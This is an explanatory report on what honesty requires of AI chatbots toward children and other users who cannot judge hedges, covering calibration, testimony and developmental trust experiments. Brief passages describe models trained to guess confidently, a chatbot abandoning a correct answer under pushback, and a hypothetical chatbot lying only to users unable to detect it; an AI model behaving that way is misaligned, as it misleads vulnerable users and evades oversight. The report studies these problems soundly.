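# Honesty obligations toward users who cannot calibrate trust in an AI

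## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Chatbots and voice assistants that run on large language models answer questions from people of every age, and some of their answers are wrong. Developers deal with this largely through wording, such as statements of uncertainty, refusals to answer, and reminders that the model makes mistakes. This wording helps only users who can act on it. This report examines what a model and the company that runs it owe to users who cannot act on it, especially young children but also some adults. Research on the question comes from developmental psychology, the philosophy of knowledge, and studies of how people rely on machines.

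Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether hamsters can eat grapes, and the chatbot is 70% sure they can. If it is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with that much confidence are right. It replies, "I think so, in small pieces, but I'm not certain."

Suppose a chatbot is asked whether a hamster can eat a grape, and it answers, "I think so, but I'm not certain." An adult understands roughly how much to trust this. They know that "I think so" is weaker than "yes", and they remember that the chatbot was wrong about the cat's medicine last month, so they take a minute to check the vet's website before feeding the hamster. A five-year-old who hears the same answer from a tablet may take "I think so" as a yes and not realise that "I'm not certain" weakens it. Nobody has told the child about the chatbot's earlier mistakes, and the child can't read the vet's website, so they give the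 hamster the grape.

The model gave both of them a true account of its confidence, but the adult came away about 70% sure and the child completely sure. It isn't clear that different wording would fix this. A plain "yes" would overstate the model's evidence, while "I don't know" would understate it and withhold an answer that is probably right. "Ask a grown-up before you feed it" might work if a grown-up is around.

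### Testimony and the ways to qualify it

Philosophers call what the chatbot gave these two people testimony. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains that testimony happens whenever one person tells another something, not only in court. In this report, the term means anything a person or machine tells someone who has not checked it first-hand. If a child hears ten facts about hamsters from a chatbot and confirms one by watching the hamster, the child has only testimony for the other nine. Philosophers still disagree about what counts as testimony, though *Epistemology of Testimony* allows that a testifier could be a reliable robot.

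An informant is whoever or whatever gives the testimony. Developmental psychologists use this word for the speakers in their experiments. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the classic procedure, in which a child watches one informant name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly, then decides whose name for a new object to accept. Selective trust means believing some informants more than others based on cues such as past accuracy or confidence.

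A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text which sequences of words are likely, and answers questions by producing likely text. It masters spelling and grammar because they follow patterns, but it has no pattern from which to work out a stranger's birthday. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model fitted to text will therefore produce some dates that look right but are wrong. The paper adds that most tests of models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who optimise for those tests teach their models to guess. Readers therefore cannot tell whether an answer is true from how well it reads. This matters even more for children, who treat confidence as a sign of knowledge.

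A hedge is wording that lowers the expressed confidence of a claim, such as "I think" or "probably". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) distinguishes ordinary assertions, which express full belief, from "guarded" ones, such as "I am pretty sure that p". A speaker who guards a claim risks less blame if it turns out false. Hedges vary in strength. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which children set how confident their own chatbot sounds. At the low setting it opens with "I'm not sure, but...", at the middle one it suggests that the user verify the answer, and at the high one it states the answer outright. A separate bar, from 0 to 100, shows how confident the model is in its reply. The designers deliberately kept the bar separate from the tone setting,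 because a chatbot can sound sure while the bar shows 40.

A model can also state its confidence as a number ("61%") or signal it without stating it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes work that separates explicit markers of confidence, such as "I'm not sure", from implicit ones, such as a wealth of detail or a mention of someone's expertise. A long, detailed answer can therefore signal confidence even if it opens with a hedge.

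Abstention goes further than hedging because the model declines to answer, whether or not it points the user to another source. A person does the same by saying "Sorry, I don't know." Self-disclosure is what a model says about being an AI, about what it cannot do and about the fact that it makes mistakes. Some users need to be told even that it is an AI. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations* (2024), a review of robotic coaches for older adults, warns that users may believe a real physician reads what they type to a medical chatbot, and *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (2025) reports the same worry about children. But a general notice that "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so only a hedge or an abstention on a particular question shows users which answers to doubt.

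### Calibration of the model and of the listener

Calibration is the match between an informant's expressed confidence and how often the informant is right. Of 100 answers given with "80% sure", 80 should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use the same figures and state the general condition: for every level of confidence $p$,

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

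Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. One wrong answer given with 80% confidence doesn't show poor calibration, since about 20 of every 100 such answers should be wrong. Calibration also doesn't imply knowledge, because an informant who is right half the time and always claims to be 50% sure is perfectly calibrated.

To measure calibration, Guo and colleagues group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. They call the result the expected calibration error. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, of which 60 are right, and 300 at 95%, of which 285 are right. The gap is 20 points in the smaller group and zero in the larger one. Since the smaller group contains a quarter of the answers, the expected calibration error is a quarter of 20, or 5 points. A child whose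 questions all fall in the smaller group would still face an average gap of 20 points, despite the low overall error.

These figures also don't measure anything about the listener. A model can use "probably" with perfect consistency and still produce a different belief in each person who hears it, because the word doesn't specify a number. Trust calibration is the match between how much a listener relies on an informant and how reliable the informant is. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) traces the idea to research on workplace automation, which aimed to help operators decide when to rely on their tools. On that account, trust is appropriate only when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so someone who trusts a good system because of its friendly voice is right only by luck.

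Overtrust is relying on an informant more than its reliability warrants, and undertrust is relying on it less. *CRiDiT* (2026), a design for a trust-calibration testbed, measures both by subtracting the machine's estimated trustworthiness from the human's estimated trust, and counts the match as good if the difference falls within a set margin. If a chatbot is right 70% of the time and the margin is 10 points, an adult who relies on it as if it were right 72% of the time is well calibrated. A child who treats it as right 98% of the time overtrusts it by 28 points, and a grandfather who treats it as right 30% of the time undertrusts it by 40. Ozturk and colleagues note that overtrust can leave children with false information that they do not know to question, while undertrust can keep them from tools that would help them learn.

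A listener can have the right amount of trust on average and still use it badly. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) makes this point about interventions in high-stakes settings, where users have to recognise when the system is more or less reliable and adapt. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 stated plainly, of which 45 are right, and 50 hedged, of which 25 are right. The model is right 70 times in all, so a listener who accepts 70 answers has the right amount of trust on average. A listener who does not notice the hedges and accepts 70 answers at random will accept about 49 truths and 21 falsehoods. One who uses the hedges, accepting all the plain answers and 20 of the hedged ones, will accept about 55 truths and 15 falsehoods.

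### What a listener needs

The adult with the hamster read the hedge, remembered the chatbot's earlier mistake, and had somewhere else to look. Psychologists call such skills epistemic vigilance. *Trust issues*, a paper on adolescents and online sources, describes it as a set of abilities for judging both the source of a claim and its content. It helps to consider the three separately when deciding how a model should word its answers, because people can lack or lose one and still have the others.

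To recognize uncertainty, a user has to understand that "I think so" is weaker than "yes". This requires vocabulary and the idea that there are positions between knowing and not knowing. In conversation, a speaker's hesitation also helps, but much of that help is lost on a screen. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Why Children Are Susceptible to Online Misinformation*, psychologist Andrew Shtulman observes that children are good at judging the people around them but have nothing to judge by when text is separated from its writer.

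An informant's track record is how often the listener has seen it be right. A listener who relies on that record infers that because the source has usually been right about this sort of thing, it is probably right now. The inference works only if the listener found out whether the earlier answers were correct. A later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a friend who announces new pets, which anyone can check by visiting the friend and seeing the puppy. Track records also differ by subject, so a friend who is reliable about puppies may often be wrong about politics.

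The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, tentatively suggests that small children may have better records of how often a speaker has been right than philosophers assume. He points out that a child's earliest conversations concern things that speaker and child can both see, such as the cat or the toy under the piano. A chatbot's answers are mostly about things the child cannot see, so a child who asks about dinosaurs may collect a hundred answers without finding out how many were right.

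Checking the answer elsewhere means going to a source that does not depend on the original informant. Shtulman recommends "lateral reading", which means verifying a claim across several websites. The hard part is finding sources that are independent of each other. In Goldman's example, hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds nothing if all four people got it from the same place. Asking a second chatbot may also add little if both were trained on much the same text.

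One of these abilities can make up for the lack of another. Someone who misses every hedge but always asks a pharmacist before taking any medicine is fairly safe. The difficult cases involve people who can use none of the three for the question they are asking.

### Who may lack which ability

A young child may lack all three. On track records, the later Stanford entry gives a standard objection to theories that require hearers to have evidence of a speaker's reliability: three-year-olds have not lived long enough to confirm many reports. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought nature had provided for this by making trust in others innate. He held that this trust is strongest in childhood and that experience later restrains it. Such trust suits a child whose parents mostly tell the truth, but whether it suits a child using a chatbot depends on how truthful the chatbot is.

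"Child" covers a wide range of maturity. ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025) uses the legal definition, anyone under 18, but also refers to "evolving capacities", the gradual gain in maturity over those years. A fifteen-year-old can understand a hedge, remember that the chatbot got last week's homework wrong, and check another source. But judging content means comparing a new claim with what one already knows, and a teenager may know little about drug doses or rental contracts. This gap matters in practice because almost two-thirds of teenagers say they use chatbots, according to a Pew figure in Brain & Life's *How AI Impacts Youth Mental Health*.

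A person with dementia may understand a hedge such as "I think so" but be unable to judge an AI by its track record. *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots* (2025) points out that they may not remember today's conversation with a care robot tomorrow. Someone else may also have to check the AI's answers. *Artificial intelligence in dementia care* (2026) notes that people can come to depend on others to interpret an AI system's output and act on it, so a hedge may need to reach the carer as well as the person who asked.

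Some people with intellectual disability may not understand a correct statement of uncertainty if it is written in a complex sentence, such as one with a qualification inside a conditional clause. *Improving the health of people with intellectual disability* (2026) looks forward to chatbots that offer health information in Easy Read, a format that simplifies text for such readers, with sources cited and a route to human support when needed. The simpler format would help readers understand how certain the AI is, and human support would help them check what it says. But simplifying the text can easily remove words such as "probably" that express uncertainty.

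Second-language readers often have trouble only with the signal. They can remember a chatbot's mistakes and check its answers in their own language, but hedging is partly a matter of convention. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) cites comparisons of how English writers hedge with how Spanish and Vietnamese writers do. A reader who knows the dictionary meaning of "I would have thought so" may still miss how much doubt it conveys.

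Then there is everyone else, on most subjects. Goldman calls it the novice/expert problem: a layperson must decide which of two rival experts to believe, without the knowledge to judge what they say. Many of an expert's statements are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that remain:

- the arguments the experts give, including how well each answers the other
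- whether other experts agree
- credentials and other appraisals by people who know the field
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman warns against judging expertise by quick, smooth delivery, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have it regardless of what they know. Chatbots answer quickly and smoothly on every subject. An adult who asks one about a drug interaction may correctly interpret its hedges but still be unable to judge its explanation, which makes the adult's position closer to a five-year-old's than it might seem.

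Belonging to a group does not determine how much a person trusts AI, or whether they trust it too much or too little. *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (2026), on disabled people's use of generative AI, traces a history of technologies designed without disabled users and argues that this history can give them good reason for scepticism. A model that adds extra warnings for every disabled user, on the assumption that they all trust it too much, could lead those who already doubt it to ignore correct answers.

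## Arguments about what honesty requires when the listener cannot judge

The chatbot in the hamster example was 70% sure and said "I think so", and the child came away certain. There are four main views about what honesty required of it:

- **The speaker view.** Honesty is a match between a speaker's words and the speaker's own confidence, so the same words are honest for every listener.
- **The listener view.** Honesty also concerns what this listener will come to believe, so the wording has to vary.
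- **The conduct view.** Where no wording can convey the uncertainty, the model has to act differently. It can stay silent, become more accurate, or send the user to a person or a source they can check.
- **The protective view.** A speaker may simplify, and perhaps say something untrue, to protect the listener.

### The speaker view

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, propose standards for what AI systems may say. They define two properties, where $S$ is any statement:

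$$\text{Honest: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S) \qquad \text{Truthful: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow S \text{ is true}$$

Evans and colleagues would enforce truthfulness rather than honesty, partly because it is hard to find out what an AI believes. Their standard forbids "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems at the time could have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. They deliberately don't make the standard depend on how any particular listener reacts. They would also like AI systems to avoid misleading people with true statements, but they think that aim is too vague to enforce.

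The best argument for giving every user the same account of a model's confidence is that it makes deception easier to catch. Evans and colleagues warn that a chatbot could tell falsehoods only to the people who know least about a subject, so that nobody who could spot the falsehoods would see them. If every user gets the same account, a parent can repeat a child's question and find out what the child was told.

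Experts also want AI tools to rate their own confidence accurately. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Overconfident AI* (2026), complains that the tools do not. He doesn't mind tentative suggestions as long as the tool flags them as tentative.

On the speaker view, the rest is up to the listener, and philosophers disagree about how much that requires. C. A. J. Coady, like Reid, did not require people to prove that testimony is reliable before trusting it, since even adults have observed too little to do so. Goldman quotes Tyler Burge's similar principle that people may accept what they are told "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". Elizabeth Fricker thinks listeners should do more and monitor a speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence, though she accepts that small children start out simply trusting. Dan Sperber and colleagues, in *Epistemic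 Vigilance* (2010), argue that people can trust each other without too much risk because they stay alert to being misled, which gives speakers a reason to be accurate.

All these accounts have difficulty with listeners who cannot recognize a reason for doubt. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You can reasonably believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A chatbot's hedge is like the speaker mentioning the blindfold. A child who doesn't understand the hedge does nothing wrong by believing the chatbot, but still ends up more confident than the evidence allows. The child also cannot pressure the chatbot to be accurate.

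Evans and colleagues suggest that users protect themselves by asking follow-up questions, such as whether they would change their mind after a day of research, but a five-year-old is unlikely to think of that. Even asking "Are you sure?" can backfire. Mishra (2026), in *Honest Non-Signals*, showed the chatbot Claude two circles of different sizes, arranged like a famous illusion in which the circles are equal. Claude correctly said that one was bigger, then took it back when Mishra asked whether this wasn't the illusion.

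### The listener view

Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* that telling someone something is different from showing them evidence, because the speaker openly takes responsibility for the truth of the statement, and this gives the listener a reason to believe it. Graham (2020), reviewing Moran's later book, gives the example of Sang-Hee, who tells him that the store closes early tonight. He believes her and changes his plans. If she is wrong, he has a right to complain.

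If Sang-Hee had said "I think it closes early", she would have promised less. But on Moran's account, an assurance works because the listener recognises that the speaker is giving one. This seems to mean that a speaker can limit an assurance only if the listener recognises the limit. A child who hears a chatbot's "I think so" as "yes" will think the chatbot has given a full assurance.

Edward Hinchman, in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, likewise argues that a speaker who tells someone something takes on some responsibility if the listener gets into trouble by believing it. These philosophers had people in mind, and nobody can hold a chatbot to account as they would Sang-Hee. If the argument also applies to chatbots, the responsibility falls on the company that offers the chatbot to children.

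The proposal in *Truthful AI* also makes some room for the listener, despite its aim of ignoring individual reactions. When a statement is ambiguous, Evans and colleagues would score the accuracy of each interpretation, weight it by how likely listeners are to interpret the statement that way, and add up the results. Suppose "I think so" scores 0.95 when people hear it as "probably" and 0.6 when they hear it as "definitely". If 90% of adults hear "probably", the score for adults is

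$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.915.$$

If only 20% of five-year-olds hear "probably", the score for them is

$$0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.67.$$

With a pass mark of 0.8, the same sentence would be acceptable from an office assistant but not from a talking toy, because the result depends on whose interpretations the evaluators count.

Adjusting a model's wording to the listener also requires knowing which way the listener is likely to err. In *Honest machines?* (2024), Hoehl and colleagues review research on how children and adults treat robots and voice assistants. They conclude that young children tend to see machines as more like people than they are, while older children and adults are more prone to overtrust machines as sources of information. In one study they cite, four-year-olds mainly asked a person for information, while five-year-olds and adults preferred a search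 engine. A company that gave its youngest users the most warnings might therefore be discouraging the children who already trusted the machine least. Hoehl and colleagues add that some of these differences may come from growing up with different technology rather than from age.

Varying the wording can also be criticized as paternalistic. Someone has to decide what a user can handle, and an alert eighty-year-old may get an answer written for a child. A model can reduce this risk by responding to what the user shows they understand instead of guessing from their age or diagnosis. Doctors and nurses do this when they ask patients to explain an instruction back in their own words. A chatbot could ask the child, "So what are you going to do before you give him the grape?" It could also give the full explanation to anyone who asks, which would make the simpler wording much easier to defend.

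### Whether exaggerated doubt is dishonest

If the child hears "I think so" as a yes, the chatbot could say "I really don't know" instead. Suppose this leaves the child about 70% sure. The child now has the right level of confidence, but the chatbot has misreported its own confidence.

On the speaker view, this is dishonest. A defender of the listener view could reply that words mean what the audience takes them to mean, so the chatbot is only translating its confidence into the child's language. But a translation has to work for the people who hear it. A parent in the same room would take "I really don't know" literally and learn nothing from an answer that is probably right. The child, who is still learning what such phrases mean, would learn this one wrongly. And if the chatbot says "I really don't know" when it is 70% confident, it has no phrase left for when it really doesn't know.

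*Truthful AI* distinguishes giving a probability from sounding unsure. If a model is 70% sure of a claim and firmly states that the chance is 30%, its statement can count as a negligent falsehood, just as it could if the model said 99%. But Evans and colleagues hold that sounding less sure always makes a statement less likely to count as one. A company worried about breaking a rule against negligent falsehoods would therefore have a reason to hedge everything.

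Evans and colleagues expect users to find constant caveats irritating and choose systems with fewer of them. That may limit excessive caveats in software for adults, but five-year-olds rarely choose their own software, and the adults who choose it for them may find the caveats reassuring. A calibration test would be a better check. If a model says "I really don't know" before giving an answer, and those answers are right 70% of the time, it is understating its confidence.

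Exaggerated doubt also does harm if it makes the listener stop believing the AI altogether. If a child stops believing a chatbot that is right 70% of the time, over 100 questions the child avoids 30 false answers and loses 70 true ones. This is a bad trade for questions about dinosaurs, but it might be a good one for questions about medicine, where one mistake can do serious harm.

A chatbot can usually be careful without misreporting its confidence. If a child asks whether a pet hamster can eat grapes, it can answer, "I think so, but ask a grown-up before you feed him." This reports its confidence accurately, and the instruction to ask a grown-up can be as firm as the danger requires because it makes no claim about probability. The child may still be too sure that grapes are safe, but an adult will have a chance to step in before the hamster eats one.

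### The conduct view

The main argument for the conduct view is that if a speaker knows the listener will miss every hedge, adding one does no good. The model's developers still control which questions it answers, how often it is right, and where it sends people for help.

Courts offer a respectable precedent for withholding information from listeners who may be unable to judge it. Goldman describes how American judges screen scientific testimony because jurors are likely to be influenced by whatever they hear from experts. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1993, judges have considered, among other things, whether the evidence has been peer reviewed and whether other scientists accept the method behind it. This screening is paternalistic, but the court doesn't lie to the jury, and it applies a public rule. A chatbot for children could be just as open about what it withholds, for example by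 saying, "I don't answer questions about how much medicine to take."

As Evans and colleagues point out, an AI that never says anything is perfectly honest and truthful, so developers have to aim for usefulness as well. How sure a model should be before it answers depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

An evasive answer can also frighten a child. The Sector's *What scares children when it comes to tech?* reports that evasion works well enough for a question like "how many hairs are on my head?", but when the question sounds ominous, children may take an evasive answer as a sign of deception or uncertainty and become worried. If a chatbot says "ask your mum" only when the answer is bad, children may also learn that the phrase means bad news. Evans and colleagues similarly argue that when a system keeps secrets, its refusals give nothing away only if it refuses consistently.

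Another option is to make the model more accurate. A child who hears every answer as a plain "yes" will trust a chatbot too much if it is right 70% of the time, but about the right amount if it is right 99% of the time. A company could get closer to that accuracy by limiting a children's chatbot to subjects it handles well, or by having it look up pet food in a vet-checked list. The remaining mistakes may become more dangerous, because people are less likely to check a source they trust. Evans and colleagues accept this and recommend extra precautions when the stakes are high.

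The last option is to send the user elsewhere, where they again face Goldman's novice/expert problem. Goldman thinks a novice who can't judge the experts' arguments may still learn something from how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other can't, the first probably knows more. The novice can also learn from the experts' interests. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

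Few children could use evidence of this kind, and adults may not do much better. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, questions whether novices can reliably settle such conflicts. "Compare several sources" may therefore be poor advice for the people who most need help, and "Ask the vet" is better because it names someone who can answer.

The second source also has to add something to the first. Goldman shows when it does, using Bayes' rule. Let $H$ be the claim that hamsters can eat grapes, $X$ the first source's agreement with it, and $Y$ the second's. The two together multiply the odds of $H$ by

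$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}.$$

Suppose a father thinks a food is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. He asks a chatbot that calls a food safe 80% of the time when it is safe and 20% of the time when it isn't. If it says the food is safe, its answer multiplies his odds by $0.8/0.2 = 4$ and leaves him 80% sure. He then asks a second chatbot, which repeats the first one's answer 90% of the time whether that answer is right or wrong. If it agrees, its answer multiplies his odds by $0.9/0.9 = 1$, so he is still 80% sure.

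Now suppose he asks a vet instead. When the chatbot has called a food safe, the vet agrees 95% of the time if it is safe and 10% of the time if it isn't. The vet's agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the food is safe by a further 9.5, which makes him about 97% sure.

David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement might be some evidence if, for example, the follower chose carefully whom to follow. Even so, a chatbot that can send a worried child to only one place should choose the vet over another chatbot.

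Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because people can sometimes check a claim later that they can't check now. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see. A chatbot could help children judge it by making predictions they can check, such as "If you keep the bean on wet paper, you should see a root in about a week." A child who sees a few of these predictions come true and a few fail has some evidence of how reliable the chatbot is about growing beans, though perhaps not about other subjects.

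### The protective view

Adults often simplify things for children, and some of what they say is strictly false. Evans and colleagues compare this to fiction, which people can enjoy while knowing it isn't true. They suggest an AI can keep the benefits by first saying it is about to tell a story. For a simplified explanation, it could say, "This is an easy way to picture it."

A child who misses "I think" may miss that warning too, but often this does little harm. A child who learns that the Earth is a ball is closer to the truth than before, and has little to unlearn when a later teacher adds that it is slightly flattened. "Grapes are safe for pets" is also simple, but a child who believes it might give one to a dog, and grapes can poison dogs.

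Some falsehoods help only if the listener doesn't notice them. Evans and colleagues give the example of a psychiatrist who says something untrue to stop a person with impaired judgement from coming to harm. They suggest an AI could often refuse to comment instead. If society allows exceptions, they want them tightly controlled, and they suggest the AI should be truthful about the kinds of situation in which it might say something false.

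Medical cases are closer comparisons. A nurse about to give a child an injection can say "This will sting for a moment" or "This won't hurt." The second may keep the child calmer for a few seconds, but then the child finds out, and the next nurse has a harder job. Longer deceptions can fail too. In *The Private Worlds of Dying Children* (1978), the anthropologist Myra Bluebond-Langner described children with leukaemia who worked out that they were dying although the adults had not told them. They often kept this to themselves because they could see that the adults did not want to discuss it.

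A doctor can be truthful with a six-year-old without giving survival statistics. The doctor can tell the parents that the treatment works in 80% of cases and tell the child, "This medicine is strong, and we'll be checking how you're doing." Both statements are true, and the child can ask for more. This works because the parents understand the number and can act on it. When a chatbot talks to a child alone, no adult is there to receive the number, which is a good reason for the chatbot to involve one.

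Dementia provides a stronger case for lying. Suppose a widow with dementia asks when her husband will be home. If she hears that he died, she may grieve as if for the first time, forget by the evening, and ask again, suffering each time without retaining the truth. But if someone tells her he'll be back at six, she may wait at the window for him, or remember on a clearer day that he is dead and wonder why people are lying to her.

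A carer can often avoid both by saying, "You're missing him. Tell me about him." This responds to her distress without asserting anything false. A chatbot has even more reason to do this, because it usually can't see her face or tell whether she is having a clear day. If she persists, it can fetch someone who knows her.

The objection about paternalism is harder to answer for lies than for simpler wording, because a person who doesn't know about a lie can't ask for the truth. One partial answer is to ask people early in the illness how they would like others to handle such questions later. This gives a carer some authority to hold things back, though the person's wishes may change as the illness goes on.

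### The "Honest Ignorance" proposal

In 2026, Franny Philos Sophia proposed "Honest Ignorance", a design principle for children's AI that draws on several of these views. Under it, the AI should provide knowledge without performing reasoning, state its uncertainty explicitly, admit its errors frankly, and pass complex questions to people.

Philos Sophia argues that content filters and lessons about AI miss part of the problem because they address what an AI says but not how sure it sounds. Philos Sophia traces the confident tone of wrong answers to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people rate highly, and people tend to prefer confident and agreeable answers. Children may depend on the AI uncritically or reject it altogether, and either way they don't learn to check what it tells them.

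The proposal therefore accounts for undertrust, but asking a model for "ignorance" is risky. If a model is 99% sure that *Tyrannosaurus* ate meat, acting unsure is the exaggerated doubt discussed above. The principle is honest only if the model admits the ignorance it has without feigning more. Stating uncertainty also helps only children who can understand the statement, so most of the protection for the youngest would have to come from referring their questions to people.

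The advice not to perform reasoning is the most doubtful part, because reasoning is sometimes the one thing a child can check. A ten-year-old who asks for the sum of a half and a third can follow the steps to five sixths and notice if one of them is wrong, but a child given only the answer has to take the chatbot's word for it. The advice makes sense when an argument would only make a claim sound better supported than it is, as a fluent explanation of hamster digestion might.

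A companion paper by Philos Sophia argues that children need to understand how language models work before they can judge them properly, and that restrictions on the AI should follow the child's development. It appeals to children's evolving capacities and to their "right to an open future", the idea that adults should protect a child's ability to make their own choices later. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of paternalism, as long as somebody actually loosens the restrictions as the child learns.

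## Experiments on whether children track who has been right

A child can learn from a chatbot's mistakes how far to trust it only if the child notices them, remembers them and considers them when deciding what to believe next. Developmental psychologists have studied these steps since the early 2000s, mostly in three- to six-year-olds and mostly with human informants. Preschoolers are fairly good at picking the more reliable of two informants, but much worse at doubting an informant when there is no other to choose.

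### Choosing between two people

*Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007) uses a typical version of the two-informant experiment, which begins with a history phase. A child watches short films of two women at a table, one in a pink shirt and one in a yellow shirt. A man puts a brush in front of them and asks each what it is called. One says it's a brush and the other says it's a plate. The experimenter pauses the film, repeats both answers and asks the child what the thing is called. The same happens with three more objects the child already knows.

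The experimenter then checks the child's memory by asking which woman was not very good at answering the questions. In the test phase, the man brings out something that few children can name, such as the plastic flapper from a toilet. The child first chooses which woman to ask. Then one woman calls it a "fep", the other calls it a "riff", and the child decides which it is. Both words are made up, so the women's track records are the only reason to prefer one. A child who ignored those records would side with the accurate woman about half the time.

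Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), in *Trust in Testimony*, found that three- and four-year-olds could say which speaker had been wrong. Children who identified the reliable or unreliable speaker across two tasks later preferred the reliable speaker's new words. In three experiments with 119 preschoolers, Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, found that four-year-olds predicted which speaker would be right in future, asked that speaker for new names and believed the answers. Three-year-olds did so only when the other speaker admitted ignorance instead of giving wrong names.

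Corriveau and Harris (2009) found that three- and four-year-olds still favoured the accurate informant up to a week later, even if nobody had asked them which informant was accurate.

### How many mistakes a child will forgive

Koenig and Harris had suggested that three-year-olds struggle with wrong names because they don't yet understand that people can hold false beliefs. Pasquini and colleagues tested this by showing children a crayon box with birthday candles inside and asking what a friend who had never seen it would expect to find. Most three-year-olds got this wrong. But once the researchers allowed for age, the children's scores did not predict whom they trusted, and 18 children who missed every question still tended to favour a speaker with a perfect record. The researchers admit that their test was hard and that another team had found a link.

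They also made the two women easier to tell apart by naming them by shirt colour, keeping them in the same seats and adding a fourth familiar object. With this help, three-year-olds could choose the accurate woman, so some of their earlier trouble may have come from losing track of which woman was which.

Real informants are rarely always right or always wrong, so Pasquini and colleagues varied the women's accuracy over two experiments. This is how often children accepted the new word from the more accurate woman:

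| Accuracy of the two women | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0%, first experiment | 50% | 80% |
| 75% and 0%, second experiment | 55% | 69% |
| 75% and 25% | 51% | 62% |

Three-year-olds did better than guessing only when one woman had made no errors. Pasquini and colleagues think children this age start by trusting everybody and stop trusting anyone who makes a mistake, so they would trust a woman who made one error out of four no more than a woman who made four. Some children objected to the memory question, saying that both women were not very good.

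One result from the second experiment doesn't fit this explanation. When the women had scored 75% and 25% and the researchers asked about each separately, three-year-olds called the better one "good" about 70% of the time and the worse one "good" about 27% of the time. They had noticed a difference, yet they chose between the women's new words more or less at random. Perhaps three-year-olds can see that a record is mixed but can't yet use it to decide whose word to accept.

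Four-year-olds could have passed the first experiment by simply trusting people who were always right and distrusting people who were always wrong. Neither rule works for the women who were right 75% and 25% of the time, but four-year-olds still showed a weak preference for the more accurate woman's words. When choosing whom to ask, they did no better than chance.

Children's trust depends on more than accuracy. *Selective Trust in Preschoolers*, a systematic review, describes an experiment by Bascandziev and Harris (2016) with 132 four- and five-year-olds. The children preferred the more attractive informant even when she made more mistakes. A company that gives its chatbot an appealing cartoon face may therefore be giving children a reason to trust it that is unrelated to its accuracy.

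### Trusting one person

In all of these experiments, the child could choose a better informant. A child who believes both informants far too readily can still pick the better one, so the results show whom children prefer but not whether they trust anyone the right amount. A child who asks a chatbot a question, however, usually hears one answer and has to decide whether to believe it.

In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* (2010), Jaswal, Croft and colleagues had three-year-olds search for a hidden sticker. An experimenter told some children the wrong location and silently marked the wrong location with an arrow for others. All the children searched in the wrong place at first. Those who saw the arrow quickly learned to look in the opposite place, but those who heard her speak kept searching where she said the sticker was. In a second study, children were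 more likely to believe a deceptive speaker they could see and hear than one they could only hear. Children might therefore trust a voice from a plain loudspeaker slightly less than a person in the room, though an animated character could restore some of that trust.

The children who saw the arrow may not have become sceptical. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children’s interpretation of unfamiliar signals* points out that a child misled by an unfamiliar signal can keep trusting the person and instead change their mind about what the signal means, deciding, for example, that an arrow means "not here". Speech leaves less room for this, since children already know what "it's in this one" means. On this reading, the arrow result is weaker evidence that children distrust people who mislead them without words, but the children who heard the false claims kept believing them.

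Three-year-olds sometimes believe what an adult tells them over what they have seen. In *Dealing with conflicting information* (2010), children watched an adult hide a toy and then heard the adult say it was somewhere else. Most three-year-olds searched where the adult said, while four- and five-year-olds searched where they had seen the toy hidden.

Vanderbilt, Heyman and Liu (2014), in *In the absence of conflicting testimony young children trust inaccurate informants*, connected the two kinds of experiment. They tested 182 three- and four-year-olds with informants who had already made mistakes. If such an informant was alone, children accepted what she said. If a neutral informant gave a different answer, they preferred the neutral one. But if the neutral informant was available and didn't volunteer an answer, children accepted the inaccurate informant's answer instead of asking. A child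 using a tablet while a parent cooks nearby is in a similar position, and may well prefer the parent's answer but accept the tablet's if the parent doesn't offer one.

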